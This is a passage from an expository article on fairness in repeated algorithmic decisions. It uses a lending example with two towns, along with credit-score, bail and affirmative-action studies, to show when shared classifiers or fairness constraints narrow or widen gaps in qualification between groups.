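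The leg-up effect also slows the closing of the gap. Loans go mainly to qualified people, and Ashby has more of them, so Ashby gets more of the benefit. If loans make people complacent instead, Ashby gets more of that too, and the gap closes faster. The factor would be 0.5 if decisions made no difference, so that 75 per cent of qualified people stayed qualified and 25 per cent of unqualified people became qualified whatever the bank did. It would be about 0.3 if acceptance and refusal swapped their effects in the example, so that lack of motivation dominated.

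### When the towns' chances differ

This result depends heavily on the assumption that transition probabilities are the same across groups. Mouzannar and colleagues had made that assumption in their earlier model, and Zhang and colleagues object that equality is harder to reach without it. The latter let the probabilities differ between groups to reflect factors such as the cost of effort and the strength of community support.

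Suppose that in Barton only 80 per cent of accepted and 50 per cent of refused qualified people stay qualified, with everything else as before. Barton's chance of staying falls from 0.852 to 0.752. A town's rate comes to rest when as many people join as drop out, which happens at

s = join / (join + 1 − stay)

With the threshold fixed at 0, this gives 0.148/0.296, or 50 per cent, for Ashby and 0.148/0.396, or about 37 per cent, for Barton. The starting rates do not affect the result, so two towns that both began at 50 per cent would end up 13 points apart. If the bank resets its threshold each round, the towns settle at about 29 and 23 per cent, which narrows the gap but leaves both worse off.

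Zhang and colleagues keep each group's probabilities constant over time. But they say the probabilities may reflect imitation, among other things, and if people imitate their neighbours, the probabilities should change as the neighbours do. A conference reviewer of their paper pointed out a related limitation, that the model doesn't include people who see how the policy affects their whole group and react to that.

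Suppose we add to the example that every extra 10 points in a town's qualification rate raises each resident's chance of being qualified next round by 1 point. With the threshold at 0, the factor rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so the gap still closes, but more slowly. If the same 10 points raised each resident's chance by 3 points, the factor would be about 1 and the gap would not close. This model and Raab and Liu's therefore differ partly in how strongly neighbours influence each other. Neighbours can have some influence without making a gap permanent, and researchers could in principle measure how much they have.

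### Rates that never settle

Even when there is only one equilibrium, the population may never reach it. Zhang and colleagues found this in a simulation based on 5,278 COMPAS records of criminal defendants, in which 52.3 per cent of African American and 39.1 per cent of Caucasian defendants had reoffended. In this experiment, being "qualified" means reoffending, and being "accepted" means going to prison. In each round, a classifier predicted who would reoffend, the transition equation gave a new reoffending rate, and the researchers resampled the records to match it.

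The experiments used 125 sets of transition probabilities. When prison made everyone less likely to reoffend, which corresponds to lack of motivation, the rate kept oscillating in 29 per cent of cases. It never did so when prison made everyone more likely to reoffend. In the mixed cases, it kept oscillating 6 per cent of the time when prison raised reoffending among people who would have reoffended anyway and lowered it among everyone else, and never when these effects were reversed.

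The rate oscillates because the classifier overcorrects. When reoffending is common, it sends many people to prison, and the next reoffending rate is low. It then sends few, and the rate goes back up. These swings are more likely when prison strongly reduces reoffending. In a related test, the rate mostly settled if prison no more than halved the chance of reoffending. Lowering the classifier's threshold, which imprisons more people, increased the share of oscillating cases from 29 to 36 per cent, and raising it reduced the share to 12 per cent.

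We can learn little about actual prisons from these results. Reviewers of the paper cited evidence that prison may increase reoffending, and one pointed out that courts use COMPAS to inform decisions about detention before trial, not prison sentences. The published experiment covers every combination of effects, but it simulates the defendants' responses, and Zhang and colleagues say that transition probabilities can be extremely hard to measure.

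The oscillation also concerns the overall rate, since the test treated the defendants as a single population. If two towns had the same transition probabilities, identical features and a shared threshold, their rates would rise and fall together while the gap between them kept shrinking. Groups can therefore be equal even if the overall rate never settles, though this is not a comfortable kind of equality.

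### Telling the three responses apart

A single pair of qualification rates isn't enough to tell how people are responding, but the effect of a temporary change might be, such as the training scheme that raised Barton's rate by 10 points and then ended. Under imitation, Barton kept part of the gain. If each new batch of residents responds only to current incentives, the gain disappears in the next round, unless the scheme has moved the bank to a different standard. If people's past decisions affect their later ones, the gain fades gradually.

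The table compares outcomes under a shared classifier with group-independent features. The second column assumes that the towns differ only in their starting rates of 90 and 60 per cent. The imitation and transition figures come from the earlier examples, with the threshold fixed at 0 for transitions.

| Response | The initial 30-point gap | What can keep a gap open | A one-off gain of 10 points in Barton |
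|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (Raab and Liu) | Lasts if the towns settle at a mixture of qualified and unqualified people | Unequal starting rates are enough | Barton keeps about 3 points and Ashby loses 3 |
| Investment (Liu and colleagues) | Closes after one round | Higher costs or smaller rewards in one town | Disappears after one round |
| Transition (Zhang and colleagues) | 21 points after one round, 5 after five, then none | Lower chances of staying or becoming qualified in one town | 7 points remain after one round and 2 after five |

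## What if equally qualified people look different to the classifier?

A shared classifier has treated Ashby and Barton evenly so far only because good borrowers have the same scores in both towns, and so do bad ones. Zhang and colleagues treat such group-independent features as a special case because they think equally qualified people from different groups often have different features. Liu and colleagues give the example of recommendation letters, whose writers tend to praise different traits in competent men and competent women. If equally qualified people have different features in the two towns, a shared rule can produce unequal approval rates even when qualification rates are equal, and can then make the qualification rates diverge.

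### Equal rates, unequal approvals

Suppose half the people in each town would repay. In Ashby the bank accepts 84 per cent of qualified applicants and 16 per cent of unqualified ones, as before. In Barton it also accepts 16 per cent of unqualified applicants, but only 70 per cent of qualified ones, because good borrowers there have scores centred on about 0.52 instead of 1. The approval rates are then

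Ashby: 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 50 per cent

Barton: 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 43 per cent

In the three-part split from Rivas and Frank, the difference in true positive rates contributes 0.5 × 0.14, or 7 points. The parts for false positive rates and qualification rates are zero, so the whole gap comes from how the bank's rule works on the two towns' scores.

The table keeps both qualification rates at 50 per cent and the bank's threshold at 0, and varies how Barton's scores differ from Ashby's.

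| Scores in Barton | Qualified accepted | Unqualified accepted | All accepted | Gap from true positive rates | Gap from false positive rates | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in Ashby | 84% | 16% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower for qualified people | 70% | 16% | 43% | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Lower for everybody | 70% | 7% | 38.5% | 7 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Noisier | 70% | 30% | 50% | 7 | −7 | 0 |

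In the second row, Barton would need a qualification rate of 63 per cent to match Ashby's approvals, so its residents would have to be better borrowers than Ashby's to get as many loans. In the last row, qualification rates and approvals are equal, but the outcome is still unequal because, of 500 good borrowers in each town, the bank refuses 150 in Barton and 80 in Ashby. Total approvals match only because the bank lends to more people in Barton who will default.

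These errors also affect who qualifies next. In the earlier transition example, where a loan helps people stay qualified, a true positive rate of 70 per cent lowers a qualified person's chance of staying qualified from 0.85 to 0.81. The qualification rate stays at 50 per cent in Ashby but gradually falls to about 44 per cent in Barton. In the investment example, qualifying raises the chance of a loan by 68 percentage points in Ashby but only 54 in Barton, so 75 per cent of people in Ashby would find qualifying worthwhile, compared with 59 per cent in Barton. Both calculations hold the bank's threshold fixed, so they don't show what happens when the bank keeps choosing the rule that suits it best.

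### A rule that fits one town better

Liu and colleagues study this with the investment model, but they let the relationship between qualification and features differ between groups. In their main example, some rule classifies each group perfectly, but no single rule does so for both.

Suppose an employer gives every applicant a written test and a practical test, each marked so that 0 is the midpoint. In the town of Ashby, skilled people always get a written mark above 0 and unskilled people never do. In the town of Barton, the skilled people are those whose two marks add up to more than 0. On a graph with one test on each axis, the line dividing skilled from unskilled people in Ashby is at 45 degrees to the dividing line in Barton. Neither town is better at the tests, and rotating one town's graph by 45 degrees gives the other's.

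The employer must use one straight line through the midpoint for everybody. Marks spread out equally in all directions from the midpoint, as they do in a symmetric bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so a line tilted away from a town's ideal one misclassifies people in proportion to the tilt. If a is the tilt as a fraction of 180 degrees, then

true positive rate = 1 − a, false positive rate = a

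A 45-degree tilt gives a = 0.25. Let a job be worth w = 0.8 and the cost of acquiring the skill be spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both towns. People acquire the skill if it costs them less than w(1 − 2a), which is therefore also the town's next qualification rate. The table gives the three possible equilibria.

| Employer's line | Tilt from Ashby's ideal | Tilt from Barton's ideal | Qualified in Ashby | Qualified in Barton | Stable? |
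|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby's ideal | 0 | 0.25 | 80% | 40% | Yes |
| Halfway | 0.125 | 0.125 | 60% | 60% | No |
| Barton's ideal | 0.25 | 0 | 40% | 80% | Yes |

To see why the equal state is unstable, consider what a tilt costs the employer. The employer loses the gain from each skilled applicant missed and pays for each unskilled one hired, so per applicant

loss from a tilt of a = a × [gain × s + cost × (1 − s)]

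where s is the town's qualification rate. Say a good recruit brings in 300 and a bad one costs 100. If Ashby's rate is 61 per cent and Barton's is 59, the bracket is 222 for Ashby and 218 for Barton. For any line between the two ideals, the tilts add up to 0.25, and the employer does best by putting all of it on the town where it costs less. That is Barton. The employer therefore adopts Ashby's ideal line, and in the next round 80 per cent of people in Ashby qualify and 40 per cent in Barton. The brackets are now 260 and 180, which gives the employer an even stronger reason to stay with Ashby's line.

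A lead of two points has become a permanent gap of 40, and if Barton had started two points ahead, the gap would have favoured Barton. When both towns are at exactly 60 per cent, the employer is indifferent among all the lines in between, but only the halfway line keeps the towns equal. Liu and colleagues prove this pattern for any strictly increasing distribution of costs, provided a qualified applicant brings in more than an unqualified one costs. They also find that the institution prefers the unequal states. With 1,000 applicants from each town, the employer in the example earns 315,000 under Ashby's line and 305,000 at the halfway line, so it has no reason of its own to keep the towns equal.

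This reverses the earlier result, in which one standard and equal costs closed any gap within a round. The towns still have identical costs and rewards, and the employer still ignores addresses. But in Barton, skilled people have only a 75 per cent chance of a job and unskilled people have a 25 per cent chance, so people there gain less from training.

When 80 per cent of applicants from Ashby and 40 per cent from Barton are qualified, the employer accepts 80 per cent of Ashby's applicants and 45 per cent of Barton's. With Ashby as group A, the difference in true positive rates contributes 20 points to this 35-point gap, the difference in false positive rates contributes −5, and the difference in qualification rates contributes 20. Even if a training scheme raised Barton's qualification rate to 80 per cent, a 15-point gap would remain until the employer changed its line.

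The size of the permanent gap depends on how badly the shared rule fits. With these costs the gap equals 2wa, where a is now the angle between the two ideals, so an angle of 9 degrees would produce a gap of only 8 points. Higher training costs in one town make the outcome worse. If costs in Barton ranged up to 2.5, only 32 per cent of its residents would qualify even under their own ideal line, compared with 40 per cent of Ashby's residents under that same line. The employer would then always return to Ashby's line, and Barton would settle at 16 per cent. A training subsidy could make a line that suits Barton sustainable again.

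### One score with two meanings

A single score can cause the same trouble. In a second example from Liu and colleagues, scores run from 0 to 1, and the cutoff for being qualified is 0.4 in one group and 0.8 in the other. Let the first group be Ashby and the second Barton, where perhaps the schools coach everybody for a college's entrance exam. An applicant who scores 0.6 is then qualified if they come from Ashby but unqualified if they come from Barton. A place is worth 0.6, and costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The towns are equal in size, and the college gains as much from a qualified student as it loses on an unqualified one.

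| College's cut-off | Qualified in Ashby | Qualified in Barton | Accepted in Ashby | Accepted in Barton | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 65% | Yes |
| 0.57 | 43% | 43% | 31% | 59% | No |
| 0.80 | 20% | 60% | 7% | 60% | Yes |

In the first row, the college accepts every qualified applicant from Barton and half of the unqualified ones. Barton's young people have less reason to study because so many will get in anyway. Barton's qualification rate is half of Ashby's and its acceptance rate is higher, so an observer who looked only at admissions would think Ashby was the disadvantaged town. In the last row, the college is strict, and Ashby's young people give up because it refuses two-thirds of those who qualify.

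The middle row is a more direct problem for the proposal that equal qualification rates amount to fairness. The rates are equal because studying improves an applicant's chances by the same 71 percentage points in both towns. But the college accepts almost twice as many people from Barton as from Ashby, and its only mistakes are rejecting qualified people from Ashby and accepting unqualified people from Barton.

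The number of equilibria depends on the reward for getting a place. With these cut-offs, both unequal states are stable only if that reward is between about 0.55 and 0.69. Below that range, only the strict cut-off is stable, and above it, only the lenient one is.

### Towns that take turns

The employer in the first example gained more from a good recruit than it lost on a bad one. The bank that serves Ashby and Barton loses more on a default (300) than it earns on a good loan (100). Liu and colleagues show that no stable equilibrium exists with the two-test features and stakes like the bank's.

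The formula for the loss from a tilt explains why. At rates of 61 and 59 per cent, the bracket is now 178 for Ashby and 182 for Barton. The bank loses more from mistakes in the town with more unqualified people, so it chooses Barton's ideal line. In the next round Barton rises to 80 per cent and Ashby falls to 40. Ashby now has more unqualified people, so the bank switches to Ashby's line, and the towns trade places every round from then on.

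Both towns have an average qualification rate of 60 per cent over time, but their rates are not equal in any single round. If each round is a new generation, as the investment model assumes, the equal average does little to help people who came of age when the rule suited the other town. The alternation depends on the bank refitting its rule to only the latest round. If the bank pooled records from two rounds, both towns would have the same rate in its data.

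### A simulation with credit scores

The assumption that each group has a perfect rule is a simplification that doesn't hold for real credit scores. Liu and colleagues therefore ran simulations with score distributions based on 301,536 American credit files from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had published in aggregate form. In these data, a defaulter is anyone who was at least 90 days late on a debt during the following 18 to 24 months. For each of four racial groups, Liu and colleagues fitted one smooth curve to the scores of people who repaid and another to the scores of people who didn't. The curves differ between groups, and within every group the two overlap heavily.

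When costs were spread evenly, giving each group its own rule instead of the shared one changed the final qualification rates by less than 3 percentage points. White and Asian rates rose, while Black and Hispanic rates fell. In the two-test example, by contrast, a town that the shared rule served badly could only gain from having its own. When costs were bunched around two values, the choice of rule had a much larger effect, and the result depended on the starting rates. In one run with separate rules and low costs for the Black group, that group's rate never settled.

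The simulations use real score curves, but the costs, rewards and people's responses are invented, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as policy advice. They justify dropping the assumption of group-independent features by arguing that, under it, their model would always end with equal qualification and equal hiring, which doesn't match the real world. This argument is weaker than it seems, because unequal costs or imitation among neighbours could also keep groups apart. Researchers have to compare equally qualified people to find out whether they look alike.

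### Do people who repay have the same scores?

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It links credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million Americans and uses VantageScore 4.0, which runs from 300 to 850. Among people who had no serious delinquency in the four years after they were scored, Black people had scored 71 points lower on average than white people, and people whose parents were in the bottom fifth by income had scored 76 points lower than people with parents in the top fifth. If features were group-independent, both differences would be zero.

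Part of this difference reflects luck rather than the score misjudging equally good borrowers. Someone who had an even chance of falling behind but happened not to counts as qualified, just like someone who was never at risk. A group with more risky members will have more of these lucky borrowers among its successes, and an accurate score should have placed them lower. Bakker and colleagues reduce the role of luck by looking at people with no late payments between 1997 and 2020. Among these people, in 2012, Black borrowers scored about 13 points lower than white borrowers, and those from the poorest families scored about 12 points lower than those from the richest. The remaining differences must come from other items in the credit file, such as balances or the age of accounts.

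The gap is wider among young people. In *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) reports that Black 25-year-olds whose records are spotless before and after they are scored have credit scores over 30 points lower than comparable white people. The difference shrinks by more than half by middle age. A lender's data therefore distort the comparison most when people are young and deciding whether a good record is worth the effort.

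Another test compares later delinquency among people with the same score. In a revised version of the study, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) report that 61 per cent of Black people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650 became seriously delinquent within four years, compared with 47 per cent of white people. Even if features are group-independent, the group with the lower repayment rate will default more often at every score, so a gap in this direction is not further evidence against that assumption.

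The size of the difference counts against the assumption. If features are group-independent, the ratio between two groups' odds of repaying is the same at every score as it is in the population. By age 30, 73 per cent of Black people and 36 per cent of white people had a recent serious delinquency, so the odds of a clean record are about 4.8 times as high for white people. At a score of 650, they are only about 1.8 times as high. The comparison is rough because the ages don't match, but it suggests that the credit score lies between the bank's score, which has the same distribution for equally qualified people, and a calibrated score, for which the ratio would be 1.

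We can expect this because a scoring company tries to predict repayment, and its score will pick up more of the difference in repayment rates when more items in a credit file differ between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration conflicts with equal average scores for equally qualified people, so improving a score's calibration while prediction remains imperfect tends to make Raab and Liu's assumption less true. Bakker and colleagues conclude that only removing the differences in repayment could cure both kinds of bias. Their conclusion, drawn from data instead of a model, is close to Raab and Liu's goal, but the first table above shows that equal rates are not enough if scores still carry different information.

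### Noisier scores

A score can also be less reliable for one group without being lower. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) looked for this among American mortgage applicants, using credit records from 2009 to 2017 for 50 million people. Because they could not see whether rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage, they checked whether every applicant fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan during the next two years.

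Their main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. The AUC was 7 per cent lower for members of racial and ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9 per cent lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for the rest. The bank's two bell curves have an AUC of 0.92, and lowering it by 7 per cent would mean centring them on 0.75 and −0.75 instead of 1 and −1. A threshold of 0 would then accept 77 per cent of qualified people and 23 per cent of unqualified people, instead of 84 and 16 per cent.

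To test whether a better model could remove the difference, Blattner and Nelson then trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 items from each credit report. Fitting a separate model to each group or giving the groups equal weight made almost no difference to the gap in accuracy. The main problem was in the credit records, since the AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences in the number of accounts, past defaults and the variety of loans together accounted for 46 to 53 per cent of the gap in accuracy. Much of the rest concerned people with no earlier default, perhaps because their incomes were more exposed to sudden shocks.

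To estimate what the noise costs, Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender who combines an applicant's score with what is typical of the applicant's group:

belief = (h × score + h₀ × group average) / (h + h₀)

Here h is the precision of the score, which falls as noise rises, and h₀ measures how similar the group's members are. If h equals h₀, an applicant who scores 2 points above the group average gets credit for 1 point. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. With that much more noise, the same applicant would get credit for about 0.34 points. If the average applicant is below the lender's standard, noise makes it harder for good applicants to stand out.

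In the model, lenders approve about 35 per cent of minority applicants and over 50 per cent of others. Making the scores equally precise for both groups would reduce the disparities in approval by up to half, even with no change in either group's risk of default. Among minority applicants, nearly half of the extra approvals would go to people who deserved a loan but had been refused.

So a large part of the approval gap may not be due to unequal qualification rates. The estimate does not apply directly to a shared classifier, because the lender in this model knows how reliable each applicant's score is, or equivalently, which group the applicant belongs to. Under a shared threshold, noise can change who gets approved without changing the number of approvals, as in the last row of the first table.

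Researchers disagree about how much a better model could help. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used score with their own machine-learning model. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better, and so these groups' standing improved. This casts doubt on the idea that lenders already extract everything useful from a thin file. It doesn't outright contradict Blattner and Nelson, since a model can become more accurate for a group without closing the difference between groups.

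A simple lack of credit files is unlikely to be the main difference between Black and white Americans in the population at large. Bakker and colleagues find that 94 per cent of Black Americans have a credit file at age 30, compared with 91 per cent of all Americans, and that Black 30-year-olds have 10 accounts on average, while white 30-year-olds have 11. Mortgage applicants may differ from the wider population because they are a selected group, and similar averages can hide a larger number of people with very few accounts in one group.

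Blattner and Nelson suggest that the noise may sustain itself, because people who get less credit now will have less informative records later. This feedback would act through the features and could continue even if qualification rates were equal. These studies do not document the further step in Liu and colleagues' model, in which people poorly served by the score put less effort into qualifying.

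### The same problem in bail decisions

The problem also arises outside credit. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) examines predictions of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial in New York City. Both a sophisticated machine-learning model and a simple regression discriminated against Black defendants, although neither was trained on race. The researchers could estimate what detained defendants would have done if released because judges differ in how many people they release and the courts assign cases to them almost at random.

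Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, trace this discrimination to inputs that differ systematically between people who would behave the same way. They measure those differences and remove them from the inputs. By their measure, the corrected algorithms no longer discriminated, and they also predicted misconduct more accurately because the method allows for the missing outcomes. If a lender could adjust its scores this way until both error rates matched, equal qualification rates would again produce equal approval rates under a single threshold, but the lender would first need to know how the applicants it refused would have repaid.

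## Do fairness constraints on decisions narrow the gap or widen it?

A lender can correct its decisions instead of its scores by maximizing profit subject to a fairness rule in every round. With qualification rates of 90 per cent in Ashby and 60 per cent in Barton, and group-independent features, the shared threshold of 0 already satisfies equal opportunity. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each town, which takes different thresholds. The most profitable way to do this is to raise the threshold to about 0.58 in Ashby and lower it to about −0.14 in Barton, so that the bank approves 60 per cent of both towns. Ashby loses about 170 loans and Barton gains about 30.

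The effect of a fairness constraint depends on what the bank would have done without it. Raab and Liu start from a bank that ignores addresses, while Zhang and colleagues start from one that sets the most profitable threshold for each town, which would approve 88 per cent of Ashby and 48 per cent of Barton. Even equal opportunity would change the second bank's decisions, because it requires a single threshold for both towns.

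### When a bad loan hurts the borrower

The best-known warning about fairness constraints comes from Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, an earlier paper by the lead author of the investment model. It follows a population through one round of lending and asks what happens to each group's average credit score. Borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose points, and people whom the bank refuses stay where they were. With the values that the paper uses for its credit data, the expected change for a borrower with score x is

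Δ(x) = 75 × ρ(x) − 150 × [1 − ρ(x)]

where ρ(x) is the chance of repayment. A loan helps on average only if that chance is above two-thirds. The change in a group's average score is the sum of Δ(x) over the people who get loans, divided by the size of the group.

Suppose the bank lends to the best applicants first and works its way down. The group's average score rises until the next borrower has a two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls, and may end up lower than it began. Liu and colleagues call the curve that tracks this change the outcome curve. They call a positive change improvement, zero change stagnation and a negative change decline.

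An unconstrained bank never causes decline if it is more cautious than its borrowers need to be. The bank in the towns meets this condition because it requires a 75 per cent chance of repayment. A fairness rule that makes it lend more can therefore move a group up towards the peak of the curve, or over the peak and down the other side.

The effect of demographic parity depends heavily on group size. If the bank set Barton's threshold for profit alone, the average resident's credit score would rise by about 28 points. Requiring equal approval rates in Barton and Ashby barely changes that gain if the towns are the same size. But if Barton had only a handful of residents, the bank would lose less by matching Ashby's 88 per cent approval rate there than by turning away good customers in Ashby, and Barton's average gain would shrink to less than 3 points. In Colby, where only 30 per cent would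 repay, the same approval rate would lower the average score by about 64 points.

Equal opportunity can overshoot in the same way. Liu and colleagues show that in some cases where one group's scores have the same distribution as the other's, only shifted down, there are group sizes at which parity is harmful and equal opportunity is helpful. Neither rule is always better, however, and equal opportunity has a weakness that parity lacks. If the disadvantaged group already has the higher true positive rate, equal opportunity can make the bank lend to fewer of its members than it would without the rule.

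The paper then applies the model to the 2003 credit files, with Black borrowers as 18 per cent of the population and white borrowers as 82 per cent. When a default cost the bank four times what a good loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and unconstrained lending did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered it. At that higher cost, an unconstrained bank requires a 91 per cent chance of repayment instead of 80, so it can relax its threshold much further before its loans lower the group's average score. A bank that underestimates a group's scores also has more room to lend before this happens, which strengthens the case for a constraint.

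These results concern average scores after one round, and a fall in one group's average does not necessarily mean that the gap between groups has grown. They also assume that refusal does no harm. Liu and colleagues note that a different version of the model could include such harm, which might suit settings where a wrongful refusal damages someone's later chances.

### When a loan changes effort

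Zhang and colleagues ask instead where qualification rates settle if the bank obeys a constraint in every round. In the earlier transition example, a loan raised anyone's chance of being qualified next time by 30 percentage points. A town's next qualification rate can then be written as

next s = 0.1 + 0.5 × s + 0.3 × (approval rate)

so that

next gap = 0.5 × gap + 0.3 × (approval gap)

Demographic parity removes the last term. The 30-point gap between Ashby and Barton falls to 15 points after one round, compared with 21 under a shared threshold and 27 under separate profitable ones. If approval instead lowers everyone's chance by 30 points, the plus sign before 0.3 becomes a minus. Ashby's extra loans then narrow the gap, and parity removes that effect. The gap after one round is still 15 points under parity, but 9 under a shared threshold and 3 under separate profitable ones.

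In these examples the gap eventually closes under all three policies, because the towns respond identically. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result (Theorem 4) for groups that have the same features but different transition probabilities. If approval helps both qualified and unqualified people, demographic parity and equal opportunity each leave a gap no larger than the unconstrained policy does. If approval reduces effort among both, each leaves a gap at least as large, and in both cases the group that was behind stays behind.

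The table illustrates this with the final rates in Ashby and Barton when the bank resets its thresholds each round. In this example, qualified people in Barton are 10 points less likely to stay qualified, whatever the bank decides.

| Bank's policy | Approval helps | Gap in points | Approval reduces effort | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, no constraint | 30% and 22% | 8.5 | 55% and 49% | 5.9 |
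| Equal opportunity | 29% and 23% | 6.2 | 55% and 48% | 7.0 |
| Demographic parity | 28% and 23% | 4.6 | 57% and 47% | 9.5 |

Even where parity works, it lowers Ashby's rate by more than it raises Barton's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that where approval reduces effort, an institution should pair the constraint with support that helps the people it accepts become or stay qualified.

Their Theorem 5 covers the reverse case, where the groups have equal transition probabilities but different features. Qualified people look alike in both groups, but unqualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. The theorem again assumes that approval helps, and it requires a good loan to earn enough relative to the cost of a default. Without a constraint, the group whose unqualified members score higher ends up ahead, because more of those members get loans and benefit from them. Equal opportunity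 always narrows this gap. Demographic parity may narrow it or reverse it, putting the other group ahead.

Zhang and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that, for any two sets of features, some transition probabilities would lead an unconstrained bank to equal qualification rates. If the features differ, imposing either fairness constraint then destroys the equality. If they are the same, equality survives both constraints. This result is less damaging to fairness constraints than it sounds, because equality between groups with different features is a coincidence. For example, Barton's good borrowers might miss out on loans because their scores are noisier, while a local advice centre happens to make up the loss exactly. Any change to the bank's thresholds would upset that balance, as would a change in the centre's budget. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that inequality is the more common outcome.

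They also simulated repeated lending with the same credit data as the 2018 paper, and demographic parity did much better. When approval was assumed to help borrowers, and African American and Caucasian borrowers to respond alike, it brought repayment rates close to equality under a wide range of transition probabilities. Equal opportunity was less reliable, and if few qualified people stayed qualified after a refusal, it made the inequality worse as loans became more helpful to unqualified borrowers. Theorem 5 does not rule this out, because qualified people in these data differ between groups. Giving African American borrowers lower transition probabilities widened the gaps.

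The two studies reach different conclusions about parity mainly because they use opposite assumptions about unqualified borrowers. In the 2018 model, defaulting leaves a borrower worse off, so lending to more people who will default harms the group. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, an unqualified person is at least as likely to become qualified after getting a loan as after being refused. The credit files cannot show which assumption is right, because both studies use assumed borrower responses.

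### The patronizing equilibrium

Loans can also weaken the incentive to qualify before anyone receives one, if people expect to get a loan whether or not they qualify. Coate and Loury proved that affirmative action can leave two groups with the same initial abilities unequally productive, so that employers are correct to believe the groups differ. The earlier three-result test shows how this can happen, again with a loan worth 1,500 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 1,000.

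Suppose again that 90 per cent of residents are qualified in Ashby and 60 per cent in Barton, and that the bank must approve the same share of applicants in each town. If each town has 1,000 applicants, the bank does best by approving 76 per cent of both. In Barton, it approves everyone who passes or gets an unclear result. Qualifying becomes as valuable there as it had been in Ashby, and 90 per cent of Barton's residents qualify in the next round. After a few small swings, both towns settle at 90 per cent.

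If Ashby instead has 5,000 applicants and the bank wants to keep approving 94 per cent of them, it must approve 940 people in Barton, including 180 of the 240 who failed. An unqualified person in Barton then has an 85 per cent chance of a loan. Qualifying raises that chance by only 15 percentage points, which is worth 225, so only 22.5 per cent of residents choose to qualify.

| Round | Ashby and Barton, equal in size | Ashby and Barton, Ashby five times as large |
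|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% and 60% | 90% and 60% |
| 1 | 81% and 90% | 90% and 23% |
| 2 | 90% and 87% | 90% and 12% |
| In the end | 90% and 90% | 90% and 10% |

In the final state of the last column, the bank approves 94 per cent of applicants in both towns, even though it knows that nine in ten people in Barton are unqualified. It doesn't become stricter in Barton because, to keep the approval rates equal, it would have to refuse five people in Ashby, most of them good borrowers, for each additional person it refused in Barton. This is Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium. Using the same standard for everybody would have raised Barton's qualification rate to 90 per cent after one round.

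In the simulation by Raab and Liu, the same state arises even though the groups are equal in size, because a lenient standard near their stable line favours unqualified people. With the payoffs used earlier for the towns, parity makes being qualified the better strategy in Ashby and the worse one in Barton, so the gap grows from 30 to 33 points in one round. Separate profitable thresholds would eventually close the gap, because each town then moves independently towards the same stable rate. In the transition example where loans help, the ranking of the two policies is reversed. Parity can widen a gap in both models, in the transition model because of how loans affect the people who receive them, and in the towns' model because easy loans reduce the reward for qualifying.

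Laboratory evidence is more favorable to affirmative action than the theory is. *Experimenting with affirmative action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) tested Coate and Loury's model, which allows either a benign outcome, where the stereotype disappears, or the patronizing one. Participants readily reached the benign outcome, but in the setting meant to produce the patronizing one they invested more than the theory predicts. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) found that subsidies to firms for hiring workers from the group that suffered discrimination almost eliminated the discrimination. But a subsidy leaves a firm free to refuse anyone, so this result is weak evidence about a rule that requires equal rates. Laboratory participants also face much simpler choices than someone deciding whether to train for years.

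### Catching up or levelling down

Mouzannar and colleagues explain why demographic parity can be a route to equality and still make people worse off. In their model the institution can see who is qualified. Left alone, it would accept exactly those people, which means 900 in Ashby and 600 in Barton. Mouzannar and colleagues show that parity then takes one of two forms. Under-acceptance turns away qualified people from the advantaged group. Over-acceptance takes in unqualified people from the disadvantaged group. If g is the advantaged group's share of the population, a bank with the towns' stakes chooses under-acceptance when

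100 × g − 300 × (1 − g) < 0

which holds when Ashby has less than 75 per cent of the applicants. The bank then accepts 600 people in each town and refuses 300 good borrowers in Ashby. Above 75 per cent it prefers to accept 900 people in every 1,000 in both towns, including 300 in Barton who will default.

In the model, people can respond in almost any way to the acceptance rates in their own group, as long as both groups respond alike. With under-acceptance, accepted qualified people make up the same share of each town's population, and so do accepted unqualified people. People in both towns therefore have the same chance of staying qualified and the same chance of becoming qualified, so the gap shrinks as it did in the transition model under a shared threshold. Mouzannar and colleagues assume that staying qualified is at least as likely as becoming qualified, which they call status quo bias.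 Under this assumption, they prove that under-acceptance leads to equality from almost any starting point, including cases where an unconstrained institution would leave the groups permanently unequal.

But with under-acceptance, the bank treats Barton exactly as it would have without the constraint. If Barton's qualification rate would have stayed at 60 per cent, it still does, and Ashby's falls to match it. The equal population is never more valuable to the institution than the unequal one would have been, and it may be less qualified, so the levelling-down objection applies here to an actual policy.

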